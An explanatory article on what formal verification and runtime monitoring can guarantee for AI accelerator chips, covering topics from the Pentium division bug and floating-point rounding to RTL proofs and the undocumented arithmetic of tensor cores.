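# Formal verification and runtime monitoring of AI hardware: what guarantees are achievable

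## What does a guarantee about an AI chip consist of?

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run neural networks fast. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying large matrices, and an accelerator gets its speed from circuits that mostly do just that. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a design or program behaves as intended on every input. Runtime monitoring checks a system while it runs, and raises an alarm or intervenes when a check fails. Engineers apply both methods to accelerators and to the software and networks that run on them, because errors in the middle of a long calculation are usually hard to spot.

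### One matrix product, from program to circuit

One line of code in JAX, a framework for numerical programs, can multiply matrix a by matrix b, scale the result by 0.125 and flip its sign. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* describes how XLA, the compiler behind JAX, handles this line. Matrix a has 1,024 × 512 entries and b has 512 × 2,048, so the line requires about a billion multiplications.

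JAX passes its compiler, XLA, a graph of elementary operations: convert the whole numbers in a to another format, multiply the matrices, multiply every entry by 0.125, and negate the result. XLA then rewrites the graph. It chooses whether to store each matrix by rows or by columns, and it merges operations to avoid writing intermediate results to main memory and reading them back. Here it merges everything into a single kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the accelerator. For common operations, XLA can call a ready-made kernel from NVIDIA's libraries. For this one, it generates a new kernel through Triton, a code generator for GPUs, which divides the matrices into 64 × 64 tiles.

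The rewriting also changes the arithmetic. The original graph does the scaling in a 16-bit number format, while the merged kernel does it in 32 bits and rounds back to 16 at the end. This is harmless here because 32 bits can hold the product of two such 16-bit numbers exactly, so only one rounding remains. But someone has to show that every rewrite the compiler can perform is harmless.

On the chip, the matrices start in a large main memory. According to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, a TPU then copies chunks of both matrices into a smaller, faster memory beside the arithmetic circuits, loads them into the matrix unit, and copies the results back chunk by chunk. The matrix unit is the part that multiplies small blocks of matrices; NVIDIA calls its version a tensor core. In most TPU generations, it is a grid of 128 × 128 cells. Each cell multiplies two numbers, adds the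 sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the total down. Multiplying an 8 × 128 block by a 128 × 128 block takes eight clock cycles.

### Five sources of a wrong answer

A design bug is a mistake in the register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies what the circuit does in each clock cycle and is the basis for manufacturing the chip. Every copy of the chip therefore has the same mistake. In a miscompilation, the program and the circuit are both correct, but the compiler produces instructions that compute something other than what the program specifies, for example by reading a matrix row by row when it is stored column by column.

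Faulty silicon affects individual chips. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, recounts that some early Intel 386 processors got 32-bit multiplications wrong, but only at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency. Intel labelled the bad ones "16 BIT S/W ONLY" and sold them. The cause was a layout with too little electrical margin, so a bad chip cannot always be clearly distinguished from a bad design. A faulty chip that returns a wrong result without an error signal causes silent data corruption, which needs its own methods of detection.

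*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, lists ways to tamper with a chip deliberately. An attacker can disturb the supply voltage or the clock, aim a laser at the circuit, or hide a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, in the design. Some of these attacks leave the neural network working normally except on inputs the attacker chooses.

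Finally, the answer can be wrong even if the whole stack works correctly. If a network has learned to classify a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign, a correct accelerator will reproduce that error exactly. Proofs about the hardware cannot rule out such errors, so the network needs its own specification and proof.

### Numbers that need rounding

Rounding makes it harder to decide what counts as a wrong result. Accelerators mostly calculate with floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. Each consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that places the point. In binary, 1.11001 × 2¹ is 11.1001, or 3 + 1/2 + 1/16 = 3.5625. Because the number of digits is fixed, most results have to be rounded.

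The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in AI work, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice, rounding each time, gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. The order in which a chip adds up many numbers, called the reduction order, can therefore change the answer even when every circuit works correctly. TPUs lessen the problem by multiplying bfloat16 numbers but keeping the sums in 32 bits.

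Small errors also accumulate. Harrison (2006), in *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, gives the example of the Vancouver stock exchange index, which started at 1,000 in 1982. The exchange's software truncated the index to three decimal places at each of several thousand recalculations a day, and within a couple of years the index had fallen to around 520. When the error was corrected, the index rose from 574.081 to 1,098.882.

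For ordinary processors, the IEEE 754 standard of 1985 requires a basic operation to return the exact result, correctly rounded. It also covers special cases such as infinities and "not a number". Anyone trying to prove a circuit correct can therefore use a specification that is already widely accepted.

### The conditional form of a guarantee

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. A proof can guarantee only that, if the listed assumptions hold, every behaviour the model covers meets the specification. *Floating-Point Verification* (Harrison, 2007) describes a chain of four parts: what people actually require, a mathematical specification, a mathematical model of the system, and the physical system. A proof connects the model to the specification. It cannot show that the specification captures the requirements or that the model matches the physical system, so engineers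 have to support those links by review, measurement and testing.

*What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually full account of the conditions behind the guarantee for seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. It lists the assumptions that the hardware works according to its specification, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. These assumptions exclude hardware design bugs, faulty silicon and hardware tampering, which are three of the five sources of error above.

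A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. The list can be long. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports theorems about encryption code written in Rust.

The list in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* includes the Rust compiler, two programs that translate the code into mathematics, the proof checker, and descriptions of processor instructions that the team copied by hand from manufacturers' manuals.

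A proof is useful because it removes large components from the trusted base. *Granite* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a processor's RTL, so nobody has to trust the RTL any more. The trusted base still includes a contract of about 700 lines specifying the processor's intended behavior and leakage, models of the memory and the outside world, the proof checker, and the program that prints the circuit in a standard hardware language. It also includes the wording of the theorem because, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, points out, a misstated theorem passes the checker and establishes nothing.

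### An adder, tested, proved and monitored

An 8-bit adder, which should return the sum of two numbers from 0 to 255, is small enough to show the difference between the methods. It has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible input pairs, so a computer can try them all. Doing this on a model of the circuit amounts to a proof for that model.

This approach becomes infeasible as the numbers get wider. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues count 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs for one instruction on two 80-bit numbers in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. Their simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished processor, so all the simulation before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of real running time. Testing at this scale can find bugs but cannot show that none are left.

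A proof gets around the numbers by using the adder's structure. The circuit is a row of identical cells. Cell k takes one bit from each input, aₖ and bₖ, plus a carry cₖ from its neighbour, and produces a sum bit sₖ and a new carry cₖ₊₁. Checking eight cases confirms that

aₖ + bₖ + cₖ = sₖ + 2cₖ₊₁.

Now write Aₖ, Bₖ and Sₖ for the numbers formed by the lowest k bits of the inputs and the output. The claim is that Aₖ + Bₖ = Sₖ + 2ᵏcₖ. For k = 0 both sides are zero. If the claim holds for some k, adding 2ᵏ(aₖ + bₖ) to both sides and applying the cell equation gives

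Aₖ₊₁ + Bₖ₊₁ = Sₖ + 2ᵏ(sₖ + 2cₖ₊₁) = Sₖ₊₁ + 2ᵏ⁺¹cₖ₊₁,

which is the claim for k + 1. After eight cells, the eight sum bits and the last carry together equal the true sum. The same argument works for 64 cells or a thousand.

A proof that an adder is correct covers only its design. If a wire in a chip later fails, the chip gives wrong sums even though the proof still holds. A runtime monitor can catch these errors. A simple one divides both inputs and the output by 3 and checks that the input remainders add up, modulo 3, to the output remainder, as they must if the sum is right. A single flipped output bit changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 3, so the monitor catches every such error. It misses any error that is a multiple of 3, and it cannot check additions the chip has not yet performed.

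Monitors have trusted bases too. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool for proving that a monitor's C code matches its specification, but this assurance still relies on trusting the Clang compiler.

### The basic tools

Few engineers write such proofs by hand. They can instead use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays. To check the adder, an engineer encodes the circuit as a formula and adds the condition that its output differs from the true sum. The solver tries values, derives what follows from them, and uses each contradiction to rule out combinations. Any solution it finds gives the engineer an input for which the adder fails, and if it proves that no solution exists, the adder is correct.

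Equivalence checking similarly looks for an input on which two designs disagree. It can, for example, compare the row of cells above with a faster replacement. The row is slow because a carry may have to pass through every cell, so chip designers often prefer a circuit that calculates the carries in parallel. Intel's engineers use equivalence checking to check that the RTL matches the lower-level circuit schematics.

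Model checking suits designs with memory, such as an adder that handles one pair of bits per clock step and stores the carry in between. Starting from the initial state, the tool finds every state the design can reach in one step, then in two, and so on until no new states appear or it reaches a set limit. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that led to it. Each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, which is the main obstacle on large designs.

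A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a mathematical proof that a person or another program supplies. The argument about the row of cells suits a proof assistant because it covers all widths at once. The part that does the checking can be small, and *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) notes that this lets people rely on AI-written proofs without relying on the AI.

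Harrison places such methods on a spectrum from narrow but highly automatic to general but needing much human guidance. A method is sound if every property it reports as true is true in the model under examination. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it handles, though this may take centuries. A model checker that stops after 50 steps can be sound for those steps without showing whether the property holds at step 51.

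### The Pentium division bug

Chip makers took up these tools in earnest after an expensive mistake in Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. The Pentium used a form of long division in base 4, which yields two bits of the answer per step. At each step, the circuit looked up the next digit, between −2 and 2, in a table of 2,048 entries indexed by the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. Because digits can be negative, a later step can correct a digit that was slightly too large. But five entries that the circuit could reach contained 0 instead of 2, which later steps could not correct.

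The Pentium's division bug appeared only when a rare run of carries led to one of the faulty table entries. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the rate at one error in 9 billion random divisions. But real data are not random. When Pratt subtracted a millionth from small whole numbers and divided them by one another, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

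Intel found the fault in its own testing in May 1994 and quietly corrected later chips. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, found it independently and publicised it. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed them. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel agreed to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million.

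Intel blamed a script that had dropped five entries while loading the table into the chip's design. Shirriff doubts this because he read the table off the silicon under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, along the line that a mathematical error would produce. The designers had to lower some boundaries in the table by 1/8 to allow for a shortcut in the adder, and they seem to have lowered one that should not have changed. Pratt had suspected the same error from the pattern of wrong answers. The physical evidence makes this error the more likely cause, although Intel's script may well have contained it.

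Pratt concluded that tests designed to exercise every reachable table entry will skip any entry the designers wrongly believe is unreachable. He also concluded that a proof checked only by hand can do harm, because it makes a machine-checked proof seem unnecessary.

Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), both at Intel, date the company's focus on proving arithmetic circuits correct to this bug. AMD and IBM took up similar work. For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues made proof the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations, and dropped the usual large campaign of random tests there. The work took about twenty person-years. The team also turned its assumptions into automatic checks that ran alongside simulations of the whole chip, and found that many of the assumptions needed refining.

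Three bugs still reached the first silicon, fewer than in any other cluster. One was missed because the specification wrongly left a condition open. Another was in logic that the team had not yet verified. In the third case, the cluster correctly followed its protocol with the memory system, but the protocol was wrong.

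## Can the circuit design of an accelerator be proved correct?

Intel could prove the Core i7's arithmetic correct because the processor's instruction set and the IEEE 754 standard specified what most results should be. Accelerators usually have less detailed specifications. Engineers have still proved individual multiply-and-add cells, floating-point units and control blocks correct for every input, but no published proof appears to cover a whole commercial accelerator.

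### From a few clock cycles to all of them

An RTL description consists of registers, which store bits, and logic that computes each register's next value once per clock cycle. The circuit's state is the contents of all its registers. For example, a ring of three one-bit registers can give three units access to a shared memory in turn. It starts in state 100, so the first unit has access. In each cycle, if an enable signal is on, the bits move one place to the right, with the last bit moving to the front. Otherwise they stay where they are. An engineer wants to prove that the first two registers never both hold a 1, because if they did, two units could write to the memory at once.

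Bounded model checking makes one copy of the logic for each clock cycle and feeds the outputs of each copy into the next. The tool adds the condition that the property fails in some cycle and passes the formula to a solver. Any solution is a run from the starting state to a violation. If no solution exists, the result is a bounded proof, which covers only the cycles in the formula.

Induction covers all cycles with two short checks. The property must hold in the starting state, and every step from a state where it holds must lead to a state where it still holds. The ring fails the second check because state 101 has the property (the first two registers are not both 1), but the next step turns it into 110. The ring can never reach 101, because it starts with a single 1, but the second check includes unreachable states that have the property.

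The engineer can repair the proof with a helper assertion, an extra property that excludes the states that made it fail. Here, the extra property is that exactly one register holds a 1. Moving the bits around does not change the number of 1s, so the helper assertion passes both checks, and it rules out 101. With it, the original property is proved for all time.

Another option is to assume the property for several consecutive cycles before checking the next one. Without the enable signal, three cycles would be enough, because two 1s circling the ring pass through 110 once every three cycles. With the signal, the ring can stay in 101 for any number of cycles and then move to 110, so no fixed number is enough. Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, call this a spurious loop and show that only another helper can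 rule it out.

Finding the helpers for a real design can take an experienced engineer months. Ding and colleagues, at UCLA and NVIDIA, had AI agents look for them, with the spurious loops as hints. They tested the agents on 587 hard properties from 13 families of designs, including GPU memory hubs and NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from NVIDIA. The agents proved 80.5% of the properties, averaged over the families. The same language model in an ordinary coding agent proved 36.4%, and a leading commercial proof tool alone proved 3.2%. For ten industrial tasks that the agents finished, the commercial tool alone found no full proof in 12 hours, but with the agents' helpers it took between 1.6 and 21 minutes. The proof for one unit of a processor interconnect needed almost a thousand helpers.

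A wrong suggestion from an agent wastes time but cannot make a false property look true, because the proof tool must also prove every helper. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the same arrangement elsewhere, with language models making suggestions and conventional tools providing the guarantee. The list of properties is a weaker point, because a bug that violates none of them would go undetected. In the NVIDIA experiments, human experts wrote or reviewed the properties.

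### Arithmetic and the growth of the state space

The three-bit ring has eight states. A multiply-and-add cell that stores three 8-bit numbers has 2²⁴ states, or about 17 million, and a 128 × 128 grid of such cells has 2³⁹³²¹⁶. Solvers work with formulas instead of visiting states one at a time, but the formulas grow with the design. Multiplication is especially hard for solvers because a single bit of the product can depend on many bits of both inputs.

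For arithmetic, engineers often write the specification as a C program, which has no clock cycles. To compare the program with the circuit, an equivalence checker gives both the same unknown inputs and lets the circuit run for as many cycles as it needs. Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2016) did this for part of a floating-point unit in an Arm GPU in *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model*. They first compared Arm's C program with a model of IEEE 754, then compared the circuit's RTL with the C program.

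To keep the formulas manageable, they split the inputs into cases such as infinities, zeros and ordinary numbers. Checking the C program for addition took about 10 seconds for infinities, but 1,124 seconds for subnormal numbers, which are too small for the usual format. The RTL and the C program gave different results for minimum and maximum when both inputs were "not a number".

In *End-to-End Framework for Novel Datatype Arithmetic Verification*, Lou, Ji and colleagues at Amazon checked a 16-bit floating-point unit with 13 functions. At first, most of the proofs ran for hours or never finished. For multiplication, the team split the inputs into six cases and then decomposed the circuit. They proved separately that its integer multiplier returns the right product, then assumed this while proving the surrounding normalisation and rounding correct.

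All 13 proofs finished within eight weeks, and the work exposed 11 bugs in the RTL and the C program. Lou and colleagues list seven of them, none of which had been found by the simulation running alongside. In one, an intermediate result had too few digits, so the circuit returned −65,504, the lowest finite number in the format, where the C program returned minus infinity. Because the C program had bugs too, a proof that the circuit matches it supports the circuit's correctness only as far as there is evidence that the program is correct.

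Intel's experience suggests that proofs stall most often on arithmetic. Satish's *Challenges of Formal Verification on Deep learning Hardware accelerator* reports full proofs for an accelerator's control unit, state machine and interface, which together had 19 bugs. The multiply-accumulate block and the data path also had 19 bugs between them, but the tools reached only bounded results for them, which is a weaker guarantee. The team also had to narrow some wide data paths to a few bits to get any results.

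Exact equality is sometimes the wrong target, because an accelerator and an ordinary processor may use different number formats or reduction orders. At Microsoft, Kamble, Choradia and colleagues, in *Precision Unveiled*, instead look for the smallest N such that

|reference result − accelerator result| < N × ulp.

An ulp, or unit in the last place, is the gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. For bfloat16 numbers between 256 and 512, it is 2. The team first tried the value of N that the chip's architect had suggested, and the tool found inputs for which it failed. They then searched for a better value on a restricted set of inputs, which is fast, before attempting a proof for all inputs. When the proof stalled, they split it by the exponent of the difference.

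Kamble and colleagues compare two C programs, so their bound applies to a chip only if someone also proves that the chip's RTL matches the second program. The rounding rules of commercial matrix units are largely undocumented, so outsiders must work them out by experiment before they can write that program.

### One cell of a systolic array

The TPU's grid of multiply-and-add cells is a systolic array. Gorodecky (2026), in *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout*, redesigned the cell of a very small one. The cell takes an input a, a stored weight w and a sum c from the cell above, all whole numbers from −128 to 127, and returns

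r = clamp(a·w + c),

where clamp replaces anything above 127 with 127 and anything below −128 with −128. For example, a = 10, w = 10 and c = 50 give 150, so the cell returns 127.

The original circuit adds c to the full 16-bit product, but Gorodecky noticed that 9 bits are enough. If the product is 256 or more, adding even the lowest possible c, −128, leaves at least 128, so the answer is always 127. If the product is −257 or less, the answer is always −128. The circuit can therefore limit the product to the 9-bit range from −256 to 255 before adding c.

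Gorodecky simulated the new and original cells on all 16,777,216 combinations of a, w and c. A separate equivalence proof matched the registers of the old and new cells by name and showed that the logic between the registers gives the same outputs for every register value. With the registers matched, the proof only has to cover one step, because two circuits that start in the same state and always take the same next step stay identical. The proof left out one debugging address, which reads a 16-bit sum that the new cells no longer compute.

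The multiply-and-add cell in Gemmini, an open-source accelerator from Berkeley, has 60 input bits. Trying all 2⁶⁰ combinations at a billion a second would take more than 36 years. In *TensorLift*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) used an SMT solver to cover them all in about 25 milliseconds. Their tool takes 686 lines of bit-level code, which another program extracts from the RTL, and simplifies them to 49 lines built around a multiplication, an addition and a clamp. The solver then proves that the simplified multiply-and-add agrees with the extracted code. The proof is probably fast because both versions multiply the same two numbers, so the solver does not have to compare two different ways of multiplying.

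Gemmini's array has 16 × 16 cells, all made from the same description, so the one proof covers all 256. The step from cells to a matrix product is another induction. If each cell adds its own product to the sum from above, and the column starts at zero, then after k cells the sum is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₖwₖ,

provided that nothing overflows. After the last cell this is one entry of the matrix product. The argument also needs every number to arrive at the right cell in the right cycle. Gao and colleagues build their descriptions of whole matrix instructions from fixed templates, and they did not prove that assembly step.

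They did prove the logic that selects how data flows through the cell, and the copying of data between memories for all addresses and values. They only tested three other kinds of operation, by comparing results with a simulator:

- pooling, which reduces each patch of an image to its largest value;
- im2col, which rearranges an image so that a convolution becomes a matrix product;
- the complete load and store sequences, which Gemmini calls mvin and mvout.

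### Accelerators without a formal instruction set

The TensorLift proofs establish that the description extracted from a circuit matches that circuit. If Gemmini's RTL contained a wrong multiplication, the description would contain it too. Finding such a mistake requires an independent specification of what the accelerator should do.

An ordinary processor's instruction set provides a specification for checking its circuit design. *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)* (2018) extends this idea to accelerators. It treats each command at the accelerator's interface as an instruction and specifies how that instruction changes the state that software can see. Complicated commands can be split into smaller instructions. An equivalence checker can then compare this model with the register-transfer-level (RTL) design one instruction at a time, without a separate specification of every internal register.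 The paper's case studies include accelerators for image blurring, encryption and a simple neural network.

Few accelerators have such a model. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) found only one open-source project that provides formal models of machine-learning accelerators, and it covers three designs. Gao and colleagues explain that the meaning of an accelerator's instructions is often scattered across RTL, informal documents and the designers' memories. A formal model is tedious to write, and the RTL may change soon afterwards. The effort is easier to justify for processors, which sell in larger numbers and stay in use longer.

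Handwritten specifications can also be wrong. An earlier specification of Gemmini gave its three load instructions one shared set of settings, while the hardware keeps three separate sets. It therefore gave wrong results for programs that load two matrices with different memory layouts, which is common when software multiplies large matrices in tiles. It also omitted pooling. TensorLift found these features because it started from the RTL, so extraction is a good way to find gaps in a handwritten specification, even though it cannot replace one.

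### Checking an accelerator against itself

*A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators* (Singh, Lonsing and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to look for bugs without a full specification. Many accelerators should return the same output for the same input, whatever came before or after. A-QED uses bounded model checking to search for a sequence of inputs in which one input appears twice and produces different outputs.

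In one example, four buffers feed four computing units in turn. A signal is meant to pause the whole design, but a bug has left buffer 4 disconnected from it. If the pause comes on buffer 4's turn, the buffer releases input 4 while its computing unit is frozen and cannot accept it. When the design resumes, the unit receives input 8 instead, and the accelerator returns the answer for input 8 in place of the one for input 4. A random test would find this only if the pause came in the exact cycle that triggers the bug. The solver can construct the case because it can set the inputs and pauses freely.

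A circuit that always returns the same wrong answer passes the consistency check. Singh and colleagues prove that two further checks rule out such errors, provided that the accelerator can always return to its starting state. The accelerator must answer within a fixed time, and it must handle each input correctly when that input comes first after a reset. Suppose an input gives a wrong answer after a long series of earlier inputs. It gives the right answer straight after a reset, so an engineer could apply it then, return the accelerator to its starting state, replay the earlier inputs and apply it again. The two answers would differ, which the consistency check would catch. The check after a reset needs a specification, but only for single operations.

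In a case study on a memory controller, A-QED took one person-day, compared with 30 for conventional verification. It found every bug the conventional method had caught and some that method had missed. Its failing examples averaged 6 clock cycles instead of 224, which made them much easier to debug.

The original method could not handle large designs. On NVDLA, which has about 16 million logic gates, it ran for 12 hours without finishing. *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition* (Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues, 2021) divides a design into smaller accelerators that pass their results along, and checks each one separately. It proves that if the parts are consistent and the whole handles single operations correctly, then the whole design is correct. A correct design can still fail the check, because a part may be inconsistent in a way that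 never affects the final output, but the team saw no such false alarms.

The researchers tried this on 109 buggy versions of various accelerators, the largest with more than 200 million gates, and found every bug that simulation had found. For NVDLA, the work took one person-month instead of nine. The most thorough consistency check still timed out on 62 of the parts, so the team often relied on one that needs less computation and compares inputs within a single batch. They had also translated NVDLA by hand into sequential C code, which removed the real circuit's parallel operation and any bugs that depend on timing between units. The results are therefore better evidence that the method finds bugs than that the accelerators had none left.

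### Designs and tests written by AI

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine the part of NVDLA that receives configuration requests and forwards them to the other units. The models listed what an attacker might target, described a threat and wrote tests for it. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests and forwarded 30 of them without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an address that no unit uses.

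The request format has no field for the sender's privileges, so the module cannot check them. This may be harmless if the surrounding chip filters requests first, and Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module. Their evidence comes from simulation, so it does not cover untested requests. Even so, a proof of NVDLA's arithmetic would not have revealed the problem, because arithmetic specifications do not cover permissions.

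Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, went further and had AI agents build a whole system, from application code through a compiler to a small processor. The project took one person five weeks. No human wrote any RTL or reviewed any proof. The strength of the evidence varies from one link to the next:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Source program to processor instructions | Lean proofs for the compiler's control constructs |
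| Specification to generated circuit parts | Lean proof |
| Generated parts to the RTL file the chip tools read | Automatic equivalence check |
| RTL file to logic gates | Automatic equivalence check |
| Logic gates to working chip | None yet |

The Lean proofs cover a minority of the circuit. Of the 902 one-bit registers in the first version that Hickey submitted for manufacture, 288 came from parts that Lean had checked. The agents wrote the RTL for the other 614 directly. For those, the last equivalence check shows only that the gates match that RTL. The two equivalence checks also rely on a solver outside Lean, because no general tool exists for importing standard RTL into Lean. Hickey expects the chip in May 2027.

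The project is good evidence that one expert with AI agents can now produce machine-checked hardware at a speed that used to require a team. However, Hickey has a long background in formal verification, and the design is small. The project provides less evidence about how well the approach would work for someone who could not judge whether the theorems state the right properties.

### What a design proof leaves out

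In a proof about RTL, every signal is a clean 0 or 1 that settles before the next clock tick. Real signals take longer to settle when the chip is hot or its voltage is low. At 25 °C and 3.3 volts, all versions of Gorodecky's array run at 50 MHz, which allows 20 nanoseconds per cycle. At 125 °C and 3.0 volts, the slowest path takes between 29 and 46 nanoseconds, and no version meets its clock target. A chip running at 50 MHz under those conditions could store wrong bits even though the equivalence proof is correct. Designers check timing with a separate calculation. Transistors also slow down as they age, so a path with little time to spare may fail after years of use. The proof also doesn't cover manufacturing defects, such as the broken wire in the adder.

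Every proof also covers a simplified version of the design. Satish treated the memories as black boxes so that the proofs would finish. The software that feeds the accelerator is usually outside the model too. *FIREBRIDGE* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that relies on data arriving in a certain order within a fixed time. Such a design can pass every test of the accelerator alone and then fail, rarely and unpredictably, when other parts of the chip delay the data. The paper's tool runs the real control software against the simulated RTL with random delays, which makes such bugs easier to find but does not prove that none remain.

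The proofs are also hard to check for anyone outside the company that made the chip. NVIDIA and Google do not publish the RTL of their data-centre accelerators. Ding and colleagues describe their five industrial design families only in general terms, so nobody outside NVIDIA can rerun those proofs or judge whether the properties were the right ones.

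## What arithmetic does a matrix unit perform?

Nobody outside the manufacturers has a complete specification of a commercial matrix unit's arithmetic. NVIDIA's manual lists the order of addition, the rounding and the treatment of very small inputs as "unspecified" (Valpey, Li and colleagues, *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, 2025). The IEEE 754 standard does not settle these details, because most matrix units do not follow it. The likely reason is that the standard would require extra circuitry to normalise and round after every addition, and neural networks tolerate rounding errors (Khattak and Mikaitis, *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, 2025). The Open Compute Project, an industry body, has standardised some 8-bit number formats but not the arithmetic on them.

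### How far rounding can move a sum

Reduction order changes the result in decimal, just as it did for the bfloat16 sum of 256, 1 and 1. On a machine that keeps four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. The exact sum is 1000.8. A specification must therefore either fix the order or allow a range of answers.

Numerical analysts have a standard formula for the range. Let u be the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause. It is 0.0005 for four decimal digits and 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each operation then returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ lies between −u and u. In a dot product a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, each product goes through at most n roundings, one when the machine forms it and up to n − 1 as the machine adds it to the others. Those roundings can change it by a factor of at most (1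 + u)ⁿ, which is no more than 1 + g, where g = nu/(1 − nu). Adding up the effects on all the products gives

|computed − exact| ≤ g × (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|),

as long as nu is below 1 and no number overflows or becomes too small for the format. The bound holds for every order of addition. For the three numbers above, it is about 1.5, and the actual errors were 0.8 and 0.2.

With 32-bit sums and n = 4,096, g is about 0.00024. With sums in bfloat16, where u is 2⁻⁸, nu reaches 1 at 256 terms and the formula no longer gives a limit. This is one reason to keep the sums in 32 bits. The bound is also of little use when large terms cancel. For example, the four-digit machine calculates 1000 + 0.4 − 1000 as 0 instead of 0.4, and that error is well within the bound.

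### Lining up and cutting off

A typical NVIDIA matrix unit multiplies several pairs of numbers exactly, finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total, and shifts the other terms to match it. It drops any digits shifted past the end, adds all the terms at once, and truncates the result to the output format. This violates the standard bound's assumption that each addition returns the exact sum, correctly rounded.

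A four-digit version of such a unit would align 1000, 0.4 and 0.4, drop both 0.4s and return 1000, regardless of the order of the inputs. Order therefore doesn't affect the result within a single step, but the unit can drop small terms entirely, even when their sum would have changed the result.

The loss can be large. In Khattak and Mikaitis's model of NVIDIA's H100, the native instruction for 8-bit inputs adds 32 products at once and keeps 13 binary places. If one product is 1 and the other 31 are 2⁻¹⁴ each, the true sum is about 1.0019, but the unit returns 1. That error is nearly a thousand times the standard bound for 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 0.000002 here. The newer B200 keeps 25 places and gets this sum right. The H100 also gets it right if the program uses a different instruction, which converts the inputs to 16 bits first.

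A matrix unit therefore needs its own error bound, which has to account for how many terms it adds at once and how many places it keeps. Valpey and colleagues cite a framework for such bounds that Blanchard, Higham and colleagues published in 2020. Anyone applying it has to find out both numbers for the chip in question.

### Recovering the rules from chosen inputs

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) work out a matrix unit's arithmetic using inputs whose result reveals one design choice at a time. To measure internal precision, they set one product to 1, another to −1, a third to 2⁻ᶜ and the rest to zero, so the exact sum is 2⁻ᶜ. The unit aligns the small term with the 1 and −1 before they cancel, so the term is lost if it is too small. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, the smallest power of two that survives is 2⁻²⁴.

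The next test replaces the small term with 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, which is one and a half times the smallest surviving value. The usual form of rounding to nearest would round this up to 2⁻²³, but the unit returns 2⁻²⁴, so it has dropped the 2⁻²⁵.

To find the grouping, Badash and colleagues fill a set of positions with large numbers that cancel and put tiny numbers everywhere else. They then compare the result with that of a run that has zeros in place of the large numbers. If the two results agree, the unit adds that set together before adding anything else. On Ampere, the only such group is the running total with the first eight products, so the unit adds the other eight in a second step. The later Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds all 16 in one step.

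Valpey and colleagues wrote competing designs as formulas and used an SMT solver to find inputs for which the designs would produce different results. They then ran those inputs on NVIDIA Volta, Turing and Ampere GPUs. Most searches took less than a second. One took just over a minute and showed that the five-term adder in Volta and Turing needs three extra bits for carries. The same search for Ampere's nine-term adder had not produced an answer after six hours.

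With the resulting formal model, the solver can also check claims about software. Two published methods use 16-bit matrix units to imitate 32-bit multiplication, and the newer one does extra work to improve accuracy. In under five minutes, the solver found inputs for which the newer method is less accurate than the older one. This happens because the newer method does the last addition outside the matrix unit, after rounding has already removed a digit that the unit would have kept.

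Chosen inputs can only reveal features that someone has thought to test for, so Khattak and Mikaitis also compared their models with the real chips on random inputs, typically ten million at a time, and investigated every mismatch. On the V100, a Volta chip, they found that adding the same terms to a product of 2.25 can give different results depending on the product's factors. Adding two terms of 2⁻²³ gives 2.25 + 2⁻²² if the product came from 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25. This happens because the unit aligns products by the sum of their factors' exponents without first normalizing them, which keeps one more low-order bit for 1.5 × 1.5.

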